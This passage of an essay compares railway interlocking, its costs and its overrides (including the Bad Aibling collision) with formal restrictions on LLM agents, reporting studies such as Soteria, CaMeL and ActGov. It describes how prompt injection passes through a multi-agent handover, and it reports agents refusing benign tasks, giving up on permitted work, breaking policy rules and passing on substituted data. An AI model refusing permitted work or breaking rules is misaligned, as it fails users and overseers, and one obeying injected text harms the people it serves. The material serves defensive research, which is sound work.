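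They wrote the properties by hand from the track layout without using the site file, so an error in the file would not also appear in the properties. The software found the errors they deliberately put into the file, such as a missing lock on part of a route, which led to a head-on collision.

Checking the 132 properties that concern a single state took less than 15 minutes. The other seven use a logic that can also describe what happens next, such as a signal's return to danger. Checking them took about 100 hours with the standard software and 10 hours with algorithms written for this task.

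Namêche is a small station, although Busard and colleagues call its size realistic, and the number of states grows very quickly as routes are added. The model also assumes that drivers obey signals, and it leaves out speed and level crossings.

### Why arriving is harder to prove than not colliding

Busard and colleagues did not prove that every train entering a route eventually leaves it. A collision happens at a definite moment, so to rule out collisions it is enough to show that no reachable state contains one. That method doesn't work for a train's failure to leave, because however long the train has waited, it might still leave. Proving that it will leave requires ruling out every endless sequence of events in which it doesn't.

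Some of those sequences are possible at any station. A driver could sit at a green signal forever, or a signaller could never request the route. The proof therefore needs assumptions about what people eventually do, and checking with those assumptions takes extra computation.

Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking*, avoided the endless sequences by simulating one day of traffic at a time. They used Braine-l'Alleud, a medium-sized Belgian station with 32 routes, and required that routes and track components keep becoming available during the day. They then put six kinds of error into the site file and simulated 100 days with each, and every kind showed up. One of them, an unnecessary condition for releasing a component, left something stuck on every simulated day but never caused a collision or derailment, so a check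 for safety alone would have missed it.

Simulation is much better at finding errors than at ruling them out. Cappart and colleagues would need to simulate about 26,500 days, which would take about five days on one processor, to estimate the chance of a violation to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, and that margin is far too wide for collisions.

### Turning an agent's plan into conditions for a prover

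He and colleagues check their airline cancellation plans with Dafny, a program verifier that Cimatti and colleagues also used. Each tool first gets a contract with a precondition, which its inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which its result will meet. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

The software then follows the plan from its first state and tracks Σ(*s*), the set of facts that must be true when the plan reaches state *s*. A tool call adds its postcondition to this set, and a branch adds its condition, or guard. Dafny then has to prove three kinds of statement.

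The first is that every tool call has valid inputs. If *g* is the guard on a call to tool *a* with inputs *v*, and *P*<sub>a</sub> is the tool's precondition, then

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*<sub>a</sub>(*v*)

The plan must also have no dead ends. If the branches out of a state have guards *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>n</sub>, at least one must always hold:

Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *g*<sub>n</sub>

Dafny accepts the cancellation plan because it has one branch for bookings up to 24 hours old and another for older ones. If the branches were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", the agent would have no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and Dafny would reject the plan.

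Finally, every policy rule must hold for the calls logged along each path. The plan that skipped the check for flown flights fails here.

Progress is much easier to prove for these plans than for trains because Soteria forbids loops. A plan with no loops and no dead ends must finish, as long as the tools respond. But it may finish by refusing the request, so the proof doesn't show that users get what they asked for.

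Long plans fail more often, so He and colleagues also prepared standard procedures, such as a refund, which a plan can use like a tool with its own contract. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed when these procedures were available, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything itself.

All of this assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition while the agent works, and stops the task if they disagree. This check would catch a cancellation tool that returned a reservation still marked as active. It would probably miss a tool that got the time zone wrong and reported a 30-hour-old booking as 22 hours old, because 22 hours is a plausible age for a booking.

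### From written instructions to formal rules

A prover can only check a plan against the rules it is given. Somebody has to write those rules, usually from a policy in ordinary language, and developers increasingly use language models to do this.

Mondl and colleagues have their translator model write rules in Cedar, a language Amazon created for access rules. Ordinary software then checks the syntax, confirms that the rules fit the tools, and looks for rules that contradict each other or have no effect. Another model judges whether the rules have the same meaning as the instructions. The first model receives the criticisms and tries again.

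They tested this on a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their translation covers substantially more, but they don't give a number.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, and the translated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They take the high rate as a sign of wide coverage. Rules that were much too strict could also produce it, and the study did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do.

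The software checks can find a badly formed rule, but a well-formed rule may still have the wrong meaning. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call the translation step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. These figures are only a rough guide, because permission rules may well be easier to translate than planning problems, and the survey gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes another translation system, also warns that models can produce plausible but incorrect rules.

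A proof can reduce the amount that people must check. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification of the policy, then writes the checking program and a proof, in the language Lean, that the program matches the specification. A person still has to compare the specification with the written policy and make sure its rules don't conflict, but doesn't have to inspect the program.

That comparison can miss mistakes, and He and colleagues were still correcting and adding rules while they audited their results. They found that no run broke a rule in the corrected set. This doesn't rule out remaining errors in that set, because an agent counts as compliant if it does something the policy forbids but the formal rules allow.

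Railways have better protection here because they compare two documents with different origins. The site file comes from the engineers who designed the scheme, while the properties come from published standards or the track layout, so a mistake in either usually shows up as a mismatch. With an agent, the formal rule is often both the standard and the thing enforced, so there is no separate document to check it against if it was mistranslated.

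A developer can create a second document by asking someone who has not seen the formal rules to read the original policy and write examples of calls it permits and forbids. Anand and colleagues used a second model to do something similar for their travel rules. The developer can also have a model translate each formal rule back into English without seeing the original policy, then compare the translation with the policy.

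### When safe parts do not make a safe whole

Large interlockings are easier to verify in pieces. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) describes a proof that splits a medium-sized interlocking into several smaller ones, each with a contract. *Automatic Verification of Parametric Specifications with Complex Topologies* (2010) reduces the safety of a complicated layout to the safety of simple stretches of track, provided the controllers of neighbouring stretches agree about the track they share.

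In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents can be combined in the same way, and found that protecting each agent separately did not protect the whole system. They used CaMeL, a version of the design described earlier. Its planning model writes a whole program before it sees any outside data, so instructions hidden in that data can't add a tool call.

In the joined system, a coordinating agent gives parts of the task to specialised agents, each of which treats the coordinator as its user. If the coordinator includes outside text in a request, the specialised agent treats that text as trusted instructions. Text that could not affect the coordinator's plan can therefore affect the specialised agent's plan, even though both agents work as designed. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users might ask for, any such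 system with two or more agents and a source of untrusted data has this weakness.

Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The software prevents instructions from depending on anything a tool returned, and the data keeps a label recording its origin as it passes between agents. Like the railway proof's condition about shared track, this remedy governs what happens where the parts meet.

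To test the remedy, they rebuilt the AgentDojo benchmark so that a coordinator had to work through two to four specialised agents. They ran 949 attack cases with each of five models, under three arrangements. The figures are the percentage of prompt injections that succeeded:

| Model | No protection | Each agent protected | Origin labels kept between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
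| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the successful attacks. The remaining 0.2% is about nine attacks out of 4,745, but all of them went through the handover. Without the proof and the explanation of how those attacks worked, such a small difference would be weak evidence for the extra protection. The benchmark's attacks were also fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested.

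The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single other agent. Outside data can still decide which of the program's existing branches the agent follows. The software that tracks where data came from can also miss some indirect influences, and so may fail to enforce the separation that the proof assumes.

### What the protection did to ordinary tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with no attack under way. Besides the 97 tasks in the rebuilt benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, they used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, after removing 29 that nobody could complete as written. Splitting the work among several agents did not in itself make AgentDojo harder. Unprotected models completed 71.0% of tasks on average before the split and 71.7% after it. Protection made a much larger difference. In this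 table, "each" means that every agent had its own protection, and "labels" means that data also kept its origin label between agents:

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: none | Each | Labels | AssetOpsBench: none | Each | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
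| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the loss came from protecting the individual agents, and the labels usually added a smaller loss. Each benchmark has around 100 tasks, so differences of a few points may be chance. That probably explains why two models did slightly better with labels on AssetOpsBench.

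The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, generally lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the stronger models' losses modest, but GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo, and Claude Fable 5 lost about as much on AssetOpsBench. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks even though they contained no attack, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without protection and 84.4% with either form of protection.

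Tasks failed mainly because the planning model had to write its whole program before it received any data. Sometimes only a tool's reply shows that another step is needed. An unprotected agent can then add the step, but a protected one can take it only if its program already includes a branch for that case. The researchers also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planning model had to write code to read replies it had not yet received.

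Fixed plans also let some mistakes through. In several maintenance tasks, a specialised agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program had no step to check for this, so it carried on with the wrong data.

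## Measuring what the restriction costs

A restriction takes money to build and maintain, and someone's time to write its rules. It also slows some work and makes some tasks impossible. These burdens often fall on different people. A railway company paid for its lever frames and signallers, while passengers sometimes waited two minutes or more because of approach locking. An agent's developer may write the rules in an afternoon and then find that each task costs twice as much to run, or that the agent now fails at tasks it used to finish.

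### Rapier's estimate for fourteen railways

In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, Rapier estimated what it would cost fourteen British railways to adopt interlocking and the block system on all their passenger lines. The companies had charged such work sometimes to revenue and sometimes to capital, and had mixed it with other jobs, so he couldn't get the figure from their accounts and counted levers instead.

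For a signal box with 15 levers, he allowed £120 for the levers, £105 for their connections, £60 for the building and £60 for the block telegraph. The total was £345, or £23 a lever, and he took £25 a lever as an upper estimate. He left out the signals because a railway would need them anyway.

The companies had told the Board of Trade that sidings, junctions and crossings met their passenger lines at 19,394 places. For each place Rapier allowed one points lever, three signal levers, and one lever for another set of points that did not touch the main line but had to be connected to the frame:

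19,394 × 5 = 96,970 levers

The fourteen railways had 10,160 miles of line, so this was nearly ten levers a mile, or about £250 a mile. His table, which allows £50 a lever for the Metropolitan Railway in London, comes to £2,439,250. The companies' total capital was £409,084,577, so the equipment would have cost about 0.6% of it.

Staff cost more over time. Rapier assumed three men for each box of 15 levers, which meant two men a mile. This matched the London and North Western's line from London to Stafford, where 88 boxes on 132 miles would need 264 men. But people disagreed about how many of these men were extra. Some argued that one signaller at a frame replaced several men working points by hand, and others that every signaller was an addition. Rapier took the middle view and counted one extra man a mile:

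| Yearly cost per mile | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages of one signaller at 24 shillings a week | £60 |
| Maintenance, at 10% of £250 | £25 |
| Interest, at 5% of £250 | £12 10s |
| Total | £97 10s |

He rounded this to £100 for most companies and added up the results. The rows of his table come to £918,700 a year, which matches the total printed under them, but he gives £928,700 in the text. The figure in the text is probably a slip, and either figure is 2.2% of the companies' yearly receipts of £41,755,190.

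Rapier then subtracted the cost of the accidents that the equipment would prevent. The fourteen companies had been paying £430,700 a year in compensation for injured passengers and damaged goods. He assumed they lost at least as much again in wrecked property of their own, half as much in delays, and a quarter as much in legal and inquiry costs, for a total of £1,184,425. He thought universal block working and interlocking would probably have prevented more than half of recent accidents, so he subtracted half the total, £592,212. That left £336,490, or 0.8% of receipts. Subtracting it from the table's £918,700 instead gives £326,488, which also rounds to 0.8%.

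The result depends heavily on the share of accidents prevented. If the equipment had prevented only a quarter of the accident costs, the net cost would have been 1.5% of receipts. At three-quarters, it would have been under 0.1%. Only the compensation figure came from actual payments. Rapier also had a reason to be optimistic, because he had designed an interlocking frame. On the other hand, he gave no value to lives and limbs beyond what the companies paid out, to avoid what he called the "sentimental part of the subject".

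The burden also looks light as a share of receipts because most receipts went on running the railway. The yearly cost, before deducting savings from fewer accidents, was 0.56% of ordinary share capital, or about 11 shillings for every £100 of shares. Rapier suggested that Parliament should cut the tax on passenger travel if it made the equipment compulsory.

The cost as a share of receipts did not rise in step with the amount of equipment. The Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway needed about 17 levers a mile, far above the average, but the yearly cost was 2.3% of its receipts. On the quiet Highland Railway, with fewer than four levers a mile, it was 2.8%. Busy lines had more points to protect, but their costs were spread over more trains.

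### Letting trains follow more closely

Rapier assumed that the new equipment would not reduce traffic. Some railway managers doubted that this was true of the block system, because it makes each train wait until the one in front has left the section. A train travelling at 30 miles an hour takes eight minutes to cross a four-mile section, so at most seven can pass in an hour.

Permissive block working removed this limit by letting a second train enter an occupied section after its driver had been warned. In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, Rapier accepted that this let trains follow one another more quickly, but said it gave very little protection. He wanted railways to build more signal boxes and shorten the sections instead.

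*Block Signalling*, a chapter from a manual of 1877, works out how short the sections would have to be. Suppose 20 trains an hour leave a terminus, one every three minutes. To leave a margin for late running, each train should clear its section in two minutes, which at 30 miles an hour means sections of one mile. Eight of the trains turn off at the first junction. The other twelve run five minutes apart, so sections of a mile and a half are short enough. Another five turn off at the next junction, and two-mile sections are short enough for the remaining seven.

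The railway could therefore keep its traffic and its rule of one train to a section, but it had to pay for the extra boxes. Dividing a four-mile section into four would take three more boxes. At Rapier's figures of three men to a box and £60 a year for each man, wages for the three boxes would come to £540 a year.

The chapter calls permissive working "no block system at all" and argues that it doesn't even save time. Each driver has to decide how much to slow down, so a careful one loses time and a careless one may hit the train in front. The chapter gives no measurements to support this. Permissive working also lasted until at least 1934, when LNER, one of Britain's largest railway companies, gave signallers rules for it in *Regulations for Train Signalling by the Permissive Block System*.

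Developers face a similar choice when several agents share a shop's customer records. Locking each record separately would let more agents work at once than locking the whole database, but the developers would have to build the separate locks.

### Soteria's tests on 207 tasks

To measure the benefits and drawbacks of Soteria, their system of checked plans and a runtime monitor, He and colleagues used 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long and varied jobs. The Toolathlon tasks they chose involve files, documents and a command line. Four models attempted every task, first with only a written policy to follow and then with Soteria.

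An agent can complete a task while breaking a rule, for instance by cancelling a booking without the required check. So the runs without Soteria have two scores, one for all completed tasks and one for tasks completed without a violation. With Soteria, the two scores are the same because no run broke a formal rule.

| Tasks and model | Completed, no restriction | Completed without a violation, no restriction | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without → with |
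|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 → $0.125 |
| Airline: Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% | $0.020 → $0.134 |
| Airline: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | $0.076 → $0.132 |
| Airline: Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 → $0.796 |
| Retail: GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 → $0.154 |
| Retail: Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 45.6% | $0.031 → $0.132 |
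| Retail: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | $0.074 → $0.195 |
| Retail: Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 → $0.640 |
| Toolathlon: GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 → $0.033 |
| Toolathlon: Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% | $0.212 → $0.037 |
| Toolathlon: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | $0.341 → $0.083 |
| Toolathlon: Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 → $0.431 |

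Every model completed more airline and retail tasks with Soteria, which restricts the agent but also gives it a plan. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 was often too cautious in the retail tasks. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 customers to a human. In one case it made 11 calls to identify the customer, the order and the replacement product, then gave up without making the exchange. With a plan, it completed the same exchange in 11 calls.

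He and colleagues also separated the effect of the plan from the effect of blocking, using two of the smaller models on the airline tasks. When they added the monitor to agents that already had plans, completion rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash, so blocking calls did not lower completion there. Blocking could lower it considerably when the agent had no plan to fall back on. Two other monitors reduced Claude Opus 4.6's retail completion from 53.5% to 44.7% (AgentSpec) and 35.1% (Agent Behavioral Contracts).

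The airline and retail tasks became more expensive because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, planning took a median of 2.7 seconds per reply and nearly eight seconds in the slowest 1% of cases. Checking the calls took almost no time. The cost of each airline task completed without a violation rose from about 61 cents to 90 cents.

On Toolathlon, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without Soteria's restrictions but only 8 with them. Only 5 of the 13 were free of violations, so Soteria still did better by that measure. With the restrictions, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 4 tasks instead of 7, but the number it completed without a violation rose from 2 to 4. GPT-5.4-mini completed 5 tasks either way, and Gemini 3 Flash completed one more with the restrictions.

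The Toolathlon tasks also cost less, since each needed only one plan. He and colleagues credit the plans with reducing wasted steps. Some agents may also have cost less because they stopped sooner. Gemini 3 Flash read files about as often with Soteria as without it, but wrote files only 62 times with it, compared with 281 times without it.

Whether the restriction was worth the five tasks Claude Opus 4.6 lost depends on what the violations would have done. The most common violations on Toolathlon were writing a file without first looking at the folder and failing to read the file back afterwards. Both are often harmless, but an agent that skips the first check will occasionally overwrite something its owner needed.

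These scores come from one attempt at each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing fewer attempts at each plan. On average, the model completed 50.8% of the tasks without a violation under Soteria, 48.0% under AgentSpec and 35.2% with no restriction. Soteria's lead over no restriction is clear, but its lead over AgentSpec could be chance. AgentSpec still let through an average of 4.4 violations per run of 50 tasks.

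Newer models have since appeared, so the percentages are dated, but better models may still need such rules. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of airline tasks, against 36% to 42% for the other three models, but it did no better than the others in retail.

The labour was small by comparison, at a few hours for each set of rules. The airline tasks needed 24 rules, the retail tasks 33, and the Toolathlon tasks 41.

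### Rules carried to unfamiliar tasks

The rules in those tests suited the tasks because people had written them for those tasks. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested rules on tasks they were not written for.

In their system, a language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and recorded attacks. A solver looks for any case where the draft would break a stated safety requirement, and people review the rules before use. When an agent proposes a tool call, software records a fixed set of facts about it, such as whether an input came from an untrusted source. A language model supplies the facts that require reading text. Ordinary software then applies the rules.

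Zhang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to read an email or web page to find out what to act on. The table shows each result first without the restriction, then with it. Completion figures are from runs with no attack.

| Model | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
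|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% → 66.7% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 6.9% → 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% → 61.7% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.1% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% → 60.0% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 6.1% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% → 43.3% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 3.6% → 0% |

The losses range from zero to about 17 percentage points. They may be somewhat understated because Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark by task-attack pair, so an ordinary task used to draft the rules may have reappeared in the test with a different attack.

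They also tested their own adaptation of CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before the agent reads outside data. It completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models. Fixed programs lost much less performance, however, when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested them on joined agents.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 10% of the tasks, compared with 60% under rules written for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no rules. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. An agent that completes only 10% of its tasks is of little use, but no attack succeeded in either case. Railway engineers would call these right-side failures, meaning failures that leave the system safe.

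Saving labour on the rules had a similar effect. Rules written by DeepSeek-v4-pro without human review and with fewer rounds of drafting allowed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks, while rules written by two other models allowed only 31.7% and 28.3%. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in all three cases, so a developer who tested only for attacks would have thought the three sets equally good.

### The range allowed to a cooling system

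Other restrictions limit how far a machine may adjust its settings. They usually make the work less efficient, without making whole tasks impossible.

Google (2016) reported that a machine learning system from its laboratory DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. The system only made recommendations, and the staff found them too much work to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly.

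Every five minutes, the system predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded combinations whose predictions were too uncertain, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' safety limits. A separate control system at the data centre then checked the choice against its own limits. The developers kept the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety. Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, as the system gained data. The developers planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

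Gamble and Gao don't say how much a wider range would have saved, so the savings lost by using the narrow one are unknown. The difference between 40% and 30% doesn't measure that loss, because 40% is a best case and 30% is an average.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to a university campus and to a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. At each step, their software considered 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded any it predicted would break one of 24 limits on the results. The cooling systems used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than under the existing rule-based controllers. The software could guarantee that its settings stayed within their limits, but the results stayed within theirs only if its predictions were right.

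In one test method, they alternated the two controllers daily so that both faced similar weather. Alternating between a narrow and a wide range in the same way would have shown how much the narrow range reduced performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

### When a restriction pays

A restriction is worth its cost if the violations it prevents would have cost more than the completed tasks, running costs and labour it uses up. Let *V* be the value of a completed task and *L* the average loss from a task with a violation. Let *c* be the share of tasks completed, *p* the share with a violation and *k* the running cost per task, with 0 for the unrestricted agent and 1 for the restricted one. If writing the rules costs *F* and they serve *N* tasks, the restriction pays when

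(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*L* > (*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>)*V* + (*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>0</sub>) + *F*/*N*

Take Claude Opus 4.6 with and without Soteria, and suppose that the rules cost $500 to write and serve 10,000 tasks, or 5 cents a task. Unrestricted, the model broke a rule in 18% of airline tasks and 44.2% of Toolathlon tasks. For the airline, the condition is

0.18*L* > −0.24*V* + 0.478 + 0.05

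The term in *V* is negative because the restricted agent completed more tasks. This gives the smallest average loss per violation at which Soteria pays:

| Value of a completed task | Airline | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.60 | $0 |
| $10 | $0 | $1.52 |
| $100 | $0 | $25 |

Even if violations do no harm, Soteria pays for itself on airline tasks worth more than $2.20, because the extra completed tasks cover the cost. On Toolathlon, it completes fewer tasks but costs less to run, so if violations do no harm, it pays for itself only when tasks are worth less than $4.22. For more valuable Toolathlon tasks, the average violation has to cost roughly a quarter of what a completed task is worth for Soteria to pay for itself. The Toolathlon figures are rough because they depend on a difference of five tasks.

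The number of tasks also matters, as it did for the Highland Railway. If the airline rules were used for only 100 tasks, writing them would add $5 to the cost of each. With tasks worth $10, a violation would then have to cost at least $17 to justify the rules.

The score for tasks completed without a violation contains an assumption about *L*. It counts a task with a violation as worth nothing, as if the damage always equalled the value of the work. This penalizes an agent too much for forgetting to read a file back and far too little for deleting a customer database.

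For prompt injection, the calculation also needs the share of runs that are attacked, which benchmarks don't measure. On AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed about 17 fewer tasks in every 100 under Zhang and colleagues' rules, which prevented about eight successful attacks in every 100 attempts. If one run in 100 is attacked, the rules are worth using only if the harm from a successful attack is at least about 210 times the value of a task, even ignoring the cost of writing and running them. If one run in 1,000 is attacked, the harm must be about 2,100 times the value of a task. That is plausible for an agent with access to a company's bank account but not for one that sorts photographs. For Qwen3.6-flash, which lost no ordinary tasks, the harm need only be about one and a half times the value of a task.

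*L* is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. If one violation in 1,000 causes a loss of $100,000 and the rest do no harm, the average loss is $100, but a test that produces 30 violations will probably not include a harmful one. The person who saves money by leaving out the restriction may not be the one who suffers the loss. Rapier's accident bill included what the railways paid to injured passengers, which may have differed from what the passengers lost.

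When the agent fails to complete a task, a person may be able to finish it, provided somebody notices the failure. Suppose a clerk can finish any failed Toolathlon task for $5. Each failure then costs $5, even if the task is worth $100, and the average loss at which Soteria is worth using falls from $25 to about 20 cents.

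## Providing for cases the table does not allow

When a restriction blocks work that somebody needs, a person can do the work another way, as the clerk does with an agent's failed tasks, or lift the restriction for a while. In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, Rapier complained that staff took locks out of interlocking frames for events such as races and fairs, probably because extra trains needed movements that the locking ruled out. Rapier wanted railways to prevent the removal of locks as well as prohibit it.

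A rule against removing locks still leaves the decision to staff who have a crowd on the platform. If only a visiting fitter can open the frame, those staff cannot remove a lock themselves. Removing a lock also takes its protection away from every train that day, including ordinary ones, and somebody has to remember to put it back.

But a railway can't refuse every exception. A failed track circuit usually keeps the signal at danger until somebody repairs it. Railways therefore have degraded working, which means running trains under procedures and verbal authority while the signalling equipment is out of use. They also allow a few exceptions in everyday operation.

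### Ways past a signal at danger

The narrowest exception is the calling-on signal, a small signal that lets a train pass a main signal at danger and enter occupied track, for example to join another train at a platform. The driver must go slowly enough to stop short of anything ahead. The interlocking usually still holds the points and locks out conflicting routes, so the exception lifts only the requirement that the track be clear.

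Release keys are part of "lock and block", a system William Sykes developed in the 1870s to link the signals of neighbouring boxes. A signaller can't clear the signal into a section until the next box releases it electrically. That box can't give another release until the train has arrived and its wheels have pressed a treadle beside the rail. If the treadle fails, the instrument stays locked even though the section is empty. The signaller then checks that the train has arrived and frees the instrument with the release key, which works even if the check was wrong.

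With verbal authority, the signaller tells the driver by telephone or radio to pass the red signal. This sets aside all the signal's conditions, but the driver normally has to run on sight, which means going slowly enough to stop within the distance he can see.

The German substitute signal replaces the conversation with a light on the main signal's post. Pachl (2018) explains in *Das Ersatzsignal* that it lets a signaller send a train while bypassing all the technical protection. The signaller must personally establish that the route is safe. Until 2018, German rules did not generally require the driver to run on sight.

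### Bad Aibling, 9 February 2016

The line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, in Bavaria, has a single track, and one signaller at Bad Aibling controlled both stations. An eastbound and a westbound train were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, but they collided between the stations at 06:47 on 9 February 2016. The collision killed 11 people, and one of the seriously injured died two months later. Germany's rail accident investigation office, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, reconstructed the events in *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018).

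Before 06:38, the signaller mistakenly set the westbound train's route through Kolbermoor and out onto the single track, when it should have waited at Kolbermoor for the eastbound train. He then tried to clear the signal for the eastbound train to leave Bad Aibling. The interlocking kept that signal at danger because the westbound train already had permission to use the line. Tests after the accident confirmed that this protection worked.

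The signaller thought the refusal was a fault, so he tried a release button meant for block equipment that has not reset after a train has passed. He pressed it together with the button for the eastbound block signal, and nothing happened. If he had pressed it with the button for the westbound block signal, the signal letting the other train out of Kolbermoor would have returned to danger.

He then lit two substitute signals, one at the end of the station and one further along the line. For the first, the equipment required only that the points be blocked from moving. For the second, it required only that the train had reached the track before the signal. Neither condition concerned an oncoming train, so the eastbound train left the interlocking's protection while the westbound train was still running under a normal clear signal.

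The rules did require the signaller to confirm for himself that the previous train had cleared the line. By then he could no longer do so, and he should have ordered the eastbound driver to run on sight. Instead he relied on the lights on his panel, which the rules did not allow while the block signals were locked. The panel did not show clearly which direction was in use. Since 1984 the railway's own instructions had called for fitting such lines with direction controls and indicators as money allowed, but this line had none.

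The signaller had been playing a game on his phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes before 06:41, and the criminal trial focused on this. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, accepts that he was distracted but argues that this doesn't explain why all the other safeguards failed. One of these was the emergency call. When the signaller realised his mistake, he pressed the wrong button and reached track workers instead of drivers. The investigators found that a call to the drivers could have prevented the collision.

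Their six recommendations included combining the two emergency buttons, setting binding requirements for direction controls, and practising more on simulators. They also recommended rules for establishing whether there is a fault. In 2018 the track operator, DB Netz, adopted a Swiss rule for this. When a signal won't clear, the signaller must first assume that he has forgotten a step or that traffic is preventing the signal from clearing. He may suspect a fault only after ruling these out.

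The last recommendation was to review the substitute signal and attach conditions to its use. The investigators suggested that the equipment could block the signal when a train has permission to leave the other end of the line. In 2018 DB Netz chose a different condition, also from Switzerland, which requires the first train to move on special authority to run on sight.

Running on sight protects well against a stationary train but less well against one approaching at full speed. Railway Gazette doubted that slowing one train would have made the Bad Aibling collision less severe. It also warned that protecting the override could lead to ever greater complexity and cost. However, the interlocking at Bad Aibling already had the necessary information, which it had used to refuse the normal signal. A fault that falsely shows an oncoming train is a harder case, because the substitute signal would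 be blocked too and the signaller would need a slower exception, such as a written order to run on sight.

### Asking a person to approve an agent's action

For agents, the usual exception is human approval. When the agent proposes a call that the rules do not allow, the surrounding program shows it to a person and runs it if the person agrees. The person is in much the same position as a signaller with a substitute signal, because the program accepts the decision whether or not anyone has checked the facts.

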